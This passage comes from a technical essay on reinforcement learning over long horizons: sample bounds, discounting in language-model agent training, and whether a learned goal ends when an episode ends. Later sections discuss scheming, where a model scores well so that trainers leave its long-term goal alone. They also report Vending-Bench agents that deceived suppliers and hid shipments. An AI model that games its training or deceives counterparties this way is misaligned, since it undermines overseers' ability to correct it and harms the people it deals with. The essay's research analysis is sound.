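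|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The best effective horizon is about $\sqrt{nH}$, here 1,000 steps, but calculating it requires knowing $H$. The learner therefore replaces $H$ in the formula with the difference between the highest and lowest discounted values in the estimated model, which it can calculate. It tries horizons of 128, 256 and so on up to 8,192 steps. For each one, it calculates a lower limit $L$ on its policy's average and an upper limit $U$ on the best possible average. If even the narrowest interval from $L$ to $U$ is wider than $\epsilon$, it doubles $n$ and starts again.

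In a weakly communicating MDP with known rewards and a simulator, this procedure stops with probability at least $1-\delta$ and returns a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$L\ \le\ g(\hat\pi)\ \le\ g^*\ \le\ U,\qquad U-L\le\epsilon.$$

It uses at most order $H/\epsilon^2$ samples per state and action, up to logarithms. Since nobody knows $H$, the owner can't calculate beforehand how many samples are sure to be enough, so the result is weaker than PAC-learnability as defined at the start. The owner can still tell when the learner has finished.

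This result is mainly about growth rates. With ten states, two actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, the published constants give an interval more than 100,000 points wide, although every average lies between 0 and 1. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise these constants and expect smaller ones to work. The weak communication condition also matters. For the server with a fast mode, the interval would never be narrower than 0.5, because a destroyed server is worth 0 and safe mode is worth 0.5. The learner would therefore never stop if its tolerance were below 0.5.

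Another algorithm in the same paper can take advantage of simple policies that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose the best policy has an average of 0.90 and a span $H$ of a million, while a simple rule has an average of 0.88 and a span of 100. With $n=10{,}000$, the term $\sqrt{H/n}$ is 10 for the best policy, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. For the simple rule it is 0.1. Adding the 0.02 gap between the two averages, the algorithm's policy is at most about 0.12 below the best, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

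### Learning without a simulator

A learner with a simulator can practise recovering from a failure at any time, but on a live server it has to wait for the failure to happen. In a hard example by Tuynman and colleagues, a rare failure sends the agent to a state from which it can return only by giving the right commands in the right order. An agent that knows the commands recovers quickly, so $H$ is at most the number of states. But learning them can take on the order of $|A|^{|S|-1}/\epsilon$ steps. With ten states, four actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 2.6 million steps, and each additional state multiplies the number by four. If the agent can get from any state to any other, on the order of $|S||A|D^2/\epsilon^2$ steps are enough for small $\epsilon$, but $D$ is very large in this example.

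Many studies of live learning instead measure regret, which is how many fewer points the agent earns in total than if it had earned the best long-run average at every step. Low regret does not guarantee a good final policy, because a policy with a poor long-run average can start out ahead of a better one and stay ahead for any number of steps.

Not knowing $H$ also increases regret. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, give an algorithm whose regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{H|S||A|T}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and $H=100$, the main term after a million steps is about 45,000 points, or 0.045 per step. If the algorithm knows $H$, the other term is of order $H|S|^2|A|$, here 20,000. If it doesn't, no algorithm can reduce that term below order $H^2|S||A|$,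 here 200,000. The main term exceeds 200,000 only after 20 million steps.

### Naming the exactly best policy

All these methods aim for an average within $\epsilon$ of the best. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) studies learners that must identify an exactly optimal policy. It covers every criterion from average reward through bias to Blackwell optimality, in MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other.

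Their main example has two states, and every move succeeds. In state 1, staying earns 2 points and moving to state 2 earns 0. In state 2, staying earns $2+\theta$ and moving to state 1 earns 3. The rewards are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. The only quantity unknown to the learner is $\theta$, which is close to zero.

Settling in state 1 gives an average of 2 and settling in state 2 gives $2+\theta$, so state 1 is better if $\theta$ is negative and state 2 is better if it is positive. At $\theta=0$ the averages are equal, but settling in state 1 has the higher bias because an agent earns 3 points for moving from state 2 to state 1 and nothing for moving from state 1 to state 2. Exactly one policy is therefore bias optimal for each value of $\theta$. But no amount of data can rule out a tiny positive value of $\theta$ when $\theta$ is zero.

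A learner that simply returns the best policy for its estimated model fails at $\theta=0$. Its estimate is above zero half the time, so it picks the wrong policy half the time, however much data it has. Boone and Tuynman solve this with an algorithm called HOPE, which tries actions at random and treats small differences as ties. After $t$ steps, its tolerance for a tie is $t^{-1/4}$:

| Steps | Tolerance for a tie | Typical error in the estimate of $\theta$ |
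|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The tolerance shrinks more slowly than the error, so at $\theta=0$ the probability that the learner detects the tie and chooses by bias approaches 1. At $\theta=0.01$, it wrongly detects a tie at first and corrects this after roughly 100 million steps. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for every criterion, including Blackwell optimality.

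However, the learner may never be able to tell that its current recommendation is right. A learner that can stop and certify its answer, with any chosen failure probability, exists only for MDPs with a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if its own gain $g$ and bias $h$ satisfy

$$g+h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

At $\theta=0$, settling in state 1 and settling in state 2 both pass this test. The policy that settles in state 1 has a bias of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. In state 1, staying scores $2+0=2$ and moving scores $0+1=1$. In state 2, moving scores $3+0=3$ and staying scores $2+1=3$. The policy that settles in state 2 has a bias of −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. In state 1, moving scores $0+0=0$ and staying scores $2-2=0$. In state 2, staying scores $2+0=2$ and moving scores $3-2=1$. Each policy's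 own action is best or tied for best in both states, so both policies are Bellman-optimal, but only the one that settles in state 1 has the best bias.

This prevents a certificate because a learner that stops after finitely many steps would very likely have seen similar data, and recommended the same policy, in a world with almost the same rewards and probabilities. The policy it recommends therefore has to be optimal in all sufficiently similar worlds. But if there are two Bellman-optimal policies, a tiny change to the world can make either one the only policy with the best average, as a slight increase or decrease in $\theta$ does in the example. If the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, it stays optimal under all small enough changes, so the learner can stop once its data rule out larger ones.

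The condition is the same for every criterion, so a learner can certify that a policy's long-run average is exactly the best in the same MDPs where it can certify Blackwell optimality. Even harmless redundancy can make this impossible. For example, if two backup tools are equally good, the learner can't certify that either is exactly best, because the other might be better by an amount too small to detect.

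For most ongoing tasks, a designer doesn't need that certificate. In the two-state example, about 400 observations are enough to estimate $\theta$ to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The learner can then choose where to settle and lose at most about 0.1 points per step, even though it may never find out which policy is best.

The designer must choose the tolerance carefully, because the loss continues for as long as the agent runs. If the reward is 1 for each step a server is up, a shortfall of 0.1 means about 36 extra days of downtime a year. A shortfall of 0.001 means just under nine hours. But with $H=100$, the $H/\epsilon^2$ rule gives 100 million samples per state and action for the smaller shortfall, instead of 10,000. The long-run average also doesn't reflect early losses, so a designer who cares about them needs a separate requirement. Boone and Tuynman suggest near-optimal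 learning as the most promising way to find policies that do well in both the short and the long run.

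## Language-model agents working past their trained length

A language-model agent's state is all the text it has read and written so far, so it has far too many possible states for the sample bounds above to be useful. Researchers still train such agents by reinforcement learning, in runs with a hard length limit and often without a discount. Without a discount, a late reward counts as much as an early one, and the main risk to an ongoing goal comes from the run's cutoff.

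### How trainers score a run

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual set-up for a model that answers maths questions in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to the text so far. The run ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit, which ranged from 786 to 4,096 tokens in their experiments. A program called a verifier then gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Earlier tokens earn 0. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer within the limit.

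Agents that use tools are trained with a similar objective. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips by searching a travel database. They scored only the finished itinerary, checking it against the user's budget and preferences and some common-sense rules. They capped each training episode at 30,000 tokens, and the formula for their objective contains no discount. Reinforcement learning with a reward that gave partial credit raised the share of test requests for which the largest model met every constraint from 19.7 to 62.8 per cent.

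Some tasks are too long to practise in full. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing code and running experiments, which can take more than 12 hours per paper. During reinforcement learning, it stopped each attempt after two hours at first, then four, and finally six. Another language model graded the code against a list of criteria, and that grade was the reward, again with no discount.

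All three groups used versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including those in mistakes the agent later corrected. Equal credit is tolerable for a run with nine tool calls but much less informative for one with 700 turns. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds the same weakness throughout the field and describes how researchers respond by also scoring individual steps.

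The groups handle the limit differently. Ayoub and colleagues run the verifier on whatever text exists, so an unfinished answer normally earns 0. Liu and colleagues grade the unfinished code. Wu and colleagues leave over-long runs out of the update, although those runs' scores still affect the comparison with the other attempts. Unlike partial-episode bootstrapping, none of these methods adds an estimate of what would have happened after the limit, and GRPO doesn't learn a value function that could supply one.

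This hardly matters for a maths question, because nothing of value happens after the answer. It matters more for a 12-hour job that the trainer stops after two hours. Starting a three-hour experiment then uses up time, and the experiment can't finish before grading.

An ongoing service fits this scheme even less well. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task as a desired end state with a test for whether the agent has reached it. Keeping a server safe has no such end state, so a trainer has to substitute a task that does, such as repairing one fault or surviving for a day.

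### Tokens, turns and tasks

A discount factor means little until someone says what counts as a step. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues trained their models on successful example runs with an average of 10,300 tokens and 9.2 tool calls. If a trainer had applied a discount factor of 0.99 to a run of that size, the weight of the final score would have depended almost entirely on the choice of step:

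| One step is | Steps in the run | Weight of the final score at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| a token | 10,300 | about $10^{-45}$ |
| a tool call | 9.2 | 0.91 |
| a whole task | 1 | 0.99 |

If the trainer discounted every token, it would need a discount factor of about 0.999991 to give the final score a weight of 0.91. Discounting every turn instead can still shrink the final score too much. Before reinforcement learning, the KLong agent already averaged 733 turns per paper, and a discount factor of 0.99 per turn would reduce its final score to 0.0006 of its value.

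In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the largest of these units. They train a model for an agent that handles successive tasks in one environment. In most of their experiments, a training run consists of four tasks, and between tasks the agent writes itself a short note about what it has learned. The return for each task is the average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks in the run. The notes bring almost no reward directly, but the agent learns to write useful ones because they help with later tasks.

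This objective includes scores on later tasks, but only up to the fourth. Suppose exploring the environment lowers the agent's score by 0.3 points on the current task and raises it by 0.2 points on each later one. Exploring is worthwhile during the first or second task, but not during the third, when only one task is left. An agent with an endless supply of tasks should explore whenever it hasn't yet done so. The 100-step server episodes have the same end effect, with steps in place of tasks.

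### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Ayoub and colleagues use a discount on purpose, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. If $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is a small reward for correct formatting, the score of a run is

$$R=\gamma^{K}r+f.$$

The reward for a correct answer shrinks the longer the model takes to reach it, and a wrong answer gets no reward regardless of length. The discount doesn't apply to the tokens of the final answer. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model dropped zeros from long numbers.

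The danger is that the model becomes brief at the expense of being right. To show when this doesn't happen, the paper turns to Blackwell optimality, the property of being optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success and $L$ the average length of its successful runs. For $\gamma$ close to 1, its expected discounted reward for correctness is approximately

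$$p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term with $L$ vanishes, so any difference in $p$ decides the ranking once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and length matters only between policies with the same $p$. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful runs. The proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. A neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens can represent infinitely many policies, but the researchers tested their models by always taking the most likely token, which leaves only finitely many behaviours.

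The discount factor $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1 for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the discount on longer reasoning. Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time, or for 400 tokens and be right 95 per cent of the time. The longer reasoning scores higher only if $0.95\gamma^{400}>0.90\gamma^{200}$, which requires $\gamma$ to exceed about 0.99973, an effective horizon of 3,700 tokens. At $\gamma=0.999$, the shorter reasoning scores 0.74 and the longer 0.64, so training would favor the shorter reasoning, which uses 200 fewer tokens but is five percentage points less accurate.

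In the main experiments, discounting shortened the responses by 13 to 22 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged:

| Test and model | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Average length without | Average length with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 tokens | 170 tokens |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 tokens | 109 tokens |
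| MATH (harder problems), Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 tokens | 385 tokens |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 tokens | 258 tokens |

A larger model, Phi-4, shortened its responses by 33 to 43 per cent on four harder tests. Its accuracy rose on three of them and fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent on the fourth.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose $\gamma$. They tried several values and, of those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy on the training problems, reported the one with the shortest responses. When they varied $\gamma$ more widely on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values consistently shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy. Strong discounting can make training collapse, because the model learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from a recent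 copy of itself.

Searching for $\gamma$ in this way works because the real goal is easy to measure. A maths answer is finished after a few hundred tokens, so the trainer can see at once whether a lower discount factor has made the model less accurate. In the slow-migration example, only a very long run would have shown that the discount factor was too low. The result is good evidence that a mild discount can remove wasted steps from a task that ends, but it provides little evidence about open-ended tasks, which have no final answer to reach sooner.

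### Longer tasks than in training

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small controlled experiment. An agent must process data tables in a fixed number of steps, such as filtering rows and then sorting them, with each step using the result of an earlier one. Before each step, it sees all the tables produced so far and two candidate actions, one of them correct. The environment rejects wrong calls without doing any damage, and the agent may make twice as many calls as the task needs. The model was trained by supervised learning to copy correct actions, so the experiment tests how skill carries over to longer tasks but not the effects of reinforcement learning.

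The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, in completed tasks out of 20, were:

| Training | Display in the test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tables | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks only | All tables | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks only | Only the tables needed next | not reported | 20 | 18 |
| Tasks of the same length as the test | All tables | 20 | 20 | 17 |

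Longer tasks are harder even for an agent whose skill never declines. If it is right 98 per cent of the time at each step and can't retry, it completes four steps with probability 0.92 and sixteen with probability 0.72. But this effect doesn't explain the second row of the table, for which the researchers placed the agent in a correct state before each decision so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect it. Its accuracy after the fourth step was still only 69 per cent in 8-step tasks and 50 per cent in 16-step tasks, the latter no better than guessing between the two candidates.

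The third row shows that the real obstacle was the old tables that accumulated during long tasks, not the number of steps. With no further training, the same model completed 18 of the tasks that took 16 steps when the display hid the contents of tables it didn't need next. It had never seen so many old tables in its 4-step training, just as the step counter never went above 100 in the server example.

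Hiding the other tables also reveals which one matters, so the researchers ran a version in which they always named the relevant table. The model then completed 7 of 20 tasks with all tables visible and 19 of 20 with only the needed ones, so the hint explains only part of the difference. The amount of text doesn't explain it, since adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks made the prompts more than four times as long but only reduced completions from 8 to 7 out of 20.

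An agent can also fail at the length it was trained on. Three copies of the model, trained on 16-step tasks with the reduced display, each completed all 50 test tasks with that display and none with the full one. Before blaming length for a failure, a tester therefore has to check what else changes as a run gets longer.

Training on longer examples doesn't reliably help. Nie and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a public simulation of school science experiments. After training on short tasks of at most 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones of 41 to 100 actions, though the long tasks were also of different kinds. Training on a mixture of lengths raised the share of its individual decisions that agreed with the reference solution from 70 to 82 per cent, but reduced the number of attempts it completed from 46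 to 27 out of 90.

*KLong* is closer to real work. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained their model to imitate a stronger model's long runs, cut into overlapping pieces short enough for their model to read. This raised the average length of its test runs from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. Its score on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 57.3 with the two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six.

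Training in two-hour runs didn't hurt the performance of an agent that normally worked for much longer, and if anything it helped slightly. The improvement at four and six hours can't be attributed to the longer limits alone, because the later stages also gave the agent more training. Separating the two effects would require comparing the time limits at equal amounts of training.

Chen, Shi and colleagues tested agents on sequences of tasks twice as long as those in training. In one of their games, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, using four buttons whose directions are shuffled in each new environment. During training, the success rate rose from 18 to 45 per cent on the first task in an environment and from 28 to 76 per cent on the fourth, when the agent could use its notes. The gains persisted in tests with eight tasks and larger grids. In a simulated computer terminal, however,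 the agent did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with each other. Eight tasks is still a short sequence, and the environments didn't change during it.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The most widely quoted figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that skills relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time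 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). After adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about those human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

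A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert 12 hours, and the model may need far more or far less time. Each task also has an end and a check, whereas a service brings new problems for as long as it runs. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can leave an agent in charge of a server for 12 hours. It also doesn't show whether agents are working past their trained length, because longer horizons could come from skills that carry over from short training runs or from companies training on longer tasks.

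Models still do worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Much of the work in an ongoing service is also hard to check, because it can take months to learn whether a decision was good.

### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests language models over long periods by having them run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model broke down in some runs. The agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear relation to when the model's context window filled up, so lack of memory didn't seem to be the cause.

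The best models have since largely overcome this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with \$500 and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of \$15,515 over five runs. The top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance.

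This is the strongest evidence here that a language-model agent can stay competent over very long runs. But nobody outside the companies knows how long their training runs were, so the test doesn't show how far past its trained length a model was working. The year-long test also isn't open-ended, because the instructions give the end date and only the bank balance on that date counts. If the agent buys a crate of drinks for \$50 in the last week and hasn't sold it by the end, its score drops by \$50, even if the next owner could sell the crate for \$100. The best policy therefore lets the shelves run empty, for the same reason that the best 100-step defender leaves the intruder in place.

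Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a shorter test at the opposite extreme, with no time for a business to recover its starting costs. Three leading models each started five real businesses with \$1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of \$89 per business, having made no sales and spent only \$65 per business on advertising. Spending little helps a model rank well over 77 hours, but a business with no customers would presumably come last over a year, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would run a lasting business best.

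### Lost skill or a different goal

Most of the failures in these experiments are losses of skill. When Nie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the reduced display and tested it with the full one, all 50 runs used up their 32 calls without finishing. The agent kept making calls that the environment rejected, which serves no goal. Petersson's agents also achieved nothing while stuck in their loops.

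An agent with a different goal would instead remain competent while working towards something its owner didn't want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes behaviour that is at least skilful. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol still earned an average of \$14,428, the second highest of any model.

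Even cheating a supplier isn't clear evidence of a different goal, since the instructions tell the agent that it will be judged solely on its final balance. Cheating can raise that balance, though most owners would object to the method. Stopping stock orders shortly before the end of the year can raise it too. To find out whether the agent had learned to neglect a business after a certain time, a tester would have to remove the end date from the instructions and see whether it still stopped ordering.

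## Whether a learned goal ends when the episode ends

If a vending agent stops ordering stock in December even when nobody has told it that the year will end, it may have learned a goal with an end date. We can't tell this from the training objective, which is only a formula for scoring behaviour. The learned goal, if there is one, is the outcome that the trained model's choices keep steering towards, even in situations that training never covered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an example of the difference, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right, which scored as well as going for the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

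Goals that differ only in their time limit, such as "recover the files before step 100" and "recover the files", can also produce identical behaviour in a 100-step episode. Some models may have no definite goal of either kind. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contrasts a "clean" goal, which is separate from the mechanisms used to pursue it, with a "messy" tangle of local habits and impulses. If a model is messy, there may be no fact about whether its goal ends with the episode until it faces a situation where this matters.

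### Where the episode really ends

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time after an action over which training puts direct pressure on the model to care about the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be far shorter. Carlsmith distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit the trainer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess.

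The period over which training counts rewards can differ in length from what a trainer calls an episode. Chen, Shi and colleagues trained a model on four successive tasks and included the rewards for later tasks in each task's return. A trainer who called each task an episode would therefore have underestimated the training's time horizon.

Forecasts complicate the definition of an episode. An overseer might reward an action today because it seems likely to raise a company's profits in five years. Carlsmith doesn't count those five years as part of the episode, because the training updates depend on the overseer's forecast, not the profits themselves. But if the forecasts are good, the highest-scoring model may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. The value estimate that partial-episode bootstrapping adds at a time limit is also a forecast, and it too can favour planning past that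 limit.

### The argument from equal scores

Without such forecasts, there is a simple argument that episodic training leaves the time span of a learned goal open:

1. Training responds only to consequences inside the episode.
2. In many tasks, a goal that stops at the end of the episode and a goal that reaches past it lead to behaviour with the same score.
3. In those tasks, the score can't determine which of the two goals the model learns.
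4. If the model learns one of them, something else about the training must explain why.

The first premise is true by definition, although a trainer may be wrong about where the episode ends. The second has to be checked task by task. Let $X(a)$ be what an action $a$ achieves inside the episode and $Y(a)$ what it achieves afterwards. The best action for the short goal is the one with the highest $X(a)$, and the best for the long goal is the one with the highest $X(a)+Y(a)$. The two goals agree whenever the same action maximises both. In Carlsmith's example, a model has ten minutes to collect gold coins. If collecting quickly now doesn't reduce what it can collect later, "as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "as many coins as possible over all time" lead to the same behaviour.

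The premise fails in the earlier example of an intruder near the end of an episode. With five turns left, the short goal favours leaving the intruder in place, while the long goal favours restoring the machine, which scores half a point less. Training therefore pushes against the long goal. But this assumes that the agent acts as if the network will continue after the episode. An agent with information about the simulator could work out that the network is about to be reset. Restoring the machine would then have no later benefit, so the long goal would also favour leaving the intruder in place.

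We can estimate how strong such a push is with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share $p$ of the model's attempts show the trait, and those attempts earn $r_1$ on average while the others earn $r_0$, the covariance is

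$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_0).$$

Suppose a fifth of the defender's attempts come from the long goal, which loses an extra half point in one episode out of 20. The difference in average reward is then −0.025 and the covariance is −0.004, so selection against the long goal is slow. If the two goals always receive the same reward, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change their shares.

The paper's first experiment trained a small table of action probabilities with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of the actions, but a trait correlated with quality also became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change. Concern for what happens after the episode would likewise stay the same if no training task gave it a chance to affect anything. But this concern could also spread without being rewarded, for instance if the models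 that plan furthest ahead also happen to be the best at the task.

### The five-minute maths problem

Carlsmith presents the cases for and against a learned goal extending past the end of the episode, using the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The case for is that goals have no time limits by default. "Solve the problem" is a natural goal for such a model to learn, and making it indifferent to whether the problem gets solved in the sixth minute would take additional training, which developers may not know how to do.

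Even a model that learns a time limit may measure it in tokens or steps, which might be more natural units during training than minutes. These don't correspond to a fixed amount of clock time. If a model learned to finish within 3,000 tokens, which took five minutes in training, it would carry on for 50 minutes when run at a tenth of the speed. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. Such a goal might also form late, when a model with many vague impulses reasons about what they have in common and settles on something more general. Some people have arrived at very long-term aims this way, but many never try to systematise their goals, so the human case is weak evidence about what a model would do.

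The other side holds that training favours goals that earn more reward within the episode. Suppose a model can spend five minutes working on a problem, with a 40 per cent chance of solving it, or writing a public appeal that gives a 60 per cent chance of somebody solving it within a century. If the problem would otherwise stay unsolved, a model that wants it solved at any time writes the appeal and scores 0, while a model that wants it solved within the episode works on it and scores 0.4 on average. That difference is large enough that training would quickly favour the second model's goal. A trainer can also create such choices on purpose, by offering the model more success later in return for less now and penalising it when it accepts.

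This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model whose goal is to have the problem solved eventually has a reason to turn down the appeal, because accepting would lead the trainer to change that goal. It then scores as well as a model with the short-term goal. Small penalties may also fail to remove a long-term goal, since training can leave habits in place when they lose only a little reward.

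In ordinary maths training, the model has nobody to appeal to, and working on the problem is the best way to get it solved by any date, so training never penalises the model for looking past the episode. But the argument that a learned goal has no deadline by default isn't strong here either. "Solve the problem" is shorter in English than the same goal with a deadline, but that doesn't show which is easier for a neural network to learn, or whether the network has learned anything beyond a set of useful habits. The example shows how a trainer could discourage a long-term goal, but not which goal a model learns when the trainer doesn't try to discourage one.

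The model's starting point may matter more than either argument. Suppose a model uses one successful habit in 60 per cent of its attempts, an equally successful one in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. Training reinforces the first habit six times as often because the model tries it six times as often. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect. If a language model has already picked up open-ended aims from human writing, reinforcement learning that is neutral about time could strengthen them.

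Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend a goal's time horizon because doing so raises the score. A model that wants something after the episode may try hard to score well so that its trainers leave its goal alone and give it more influence. Carlsmith calls this scheming if the model does it to gain power for itself or other AIs. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation, and trained by the standard methods of 2023. A model can have a long-term goal without scheming, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models learn such goals. Training also changes a network in tiny steps, and making a goal reach slightly further ahead may not raise the score if the model still can't expect to gain anything within that time.

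### How short-sighted training can reward later episodes

A discount factor of zero seems to guarantee that training ignores the future, because it scores each action only on its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent can't see that action, but its reward depends on it:

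| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. If each round is a separate episode, a short-sighted agent should defect.

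Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, almost always defected when the discount factor was zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They ranked learners by their reward in the last round before each replacement. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that had been cooperating benefited in that last round from its earlier choice, so it scored better than a constant defector and was more likely to be copied, even though its own updates still favoured defecting.

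Cooperation could arise even without this second layer of selection. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and occasional random actions cooperated in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three runs out of five. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so it learns the value of defecting mostly during streaks of defection, which earn −0.5 per round, and the value of cooperating mostly during streaks of cooperation, which earn 0. The two estimates can then stay close enough for cooperation to persist.

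These agents are too simple to have a long-term goal. The REINFORCE agents consist of a single adjustable number, and the Q-learning agents store one value for each action, so the experiment bears on the argument's first premise. With population-based training, the episode in Carlsmith's sense was longer than one round, even though the discount factor was zero and the trainer called each round an episode.

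A company adds a similar layer of selection when it trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best results months later. Carlsmith expects such outer layers to have a much weaker effect than the direct updates to a model. They also depend on actions being able to affect later episodes. A defender trained on a live service can leave something behind for its successor, which is impossible in a simulator that starts every run with a fresh network.

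Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and a replacement after every round. The method worked poorly in a simulated news service. The recommender there was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, and it could raise its score by changing what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training sped up both changes.

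### What reinforcement learning favours

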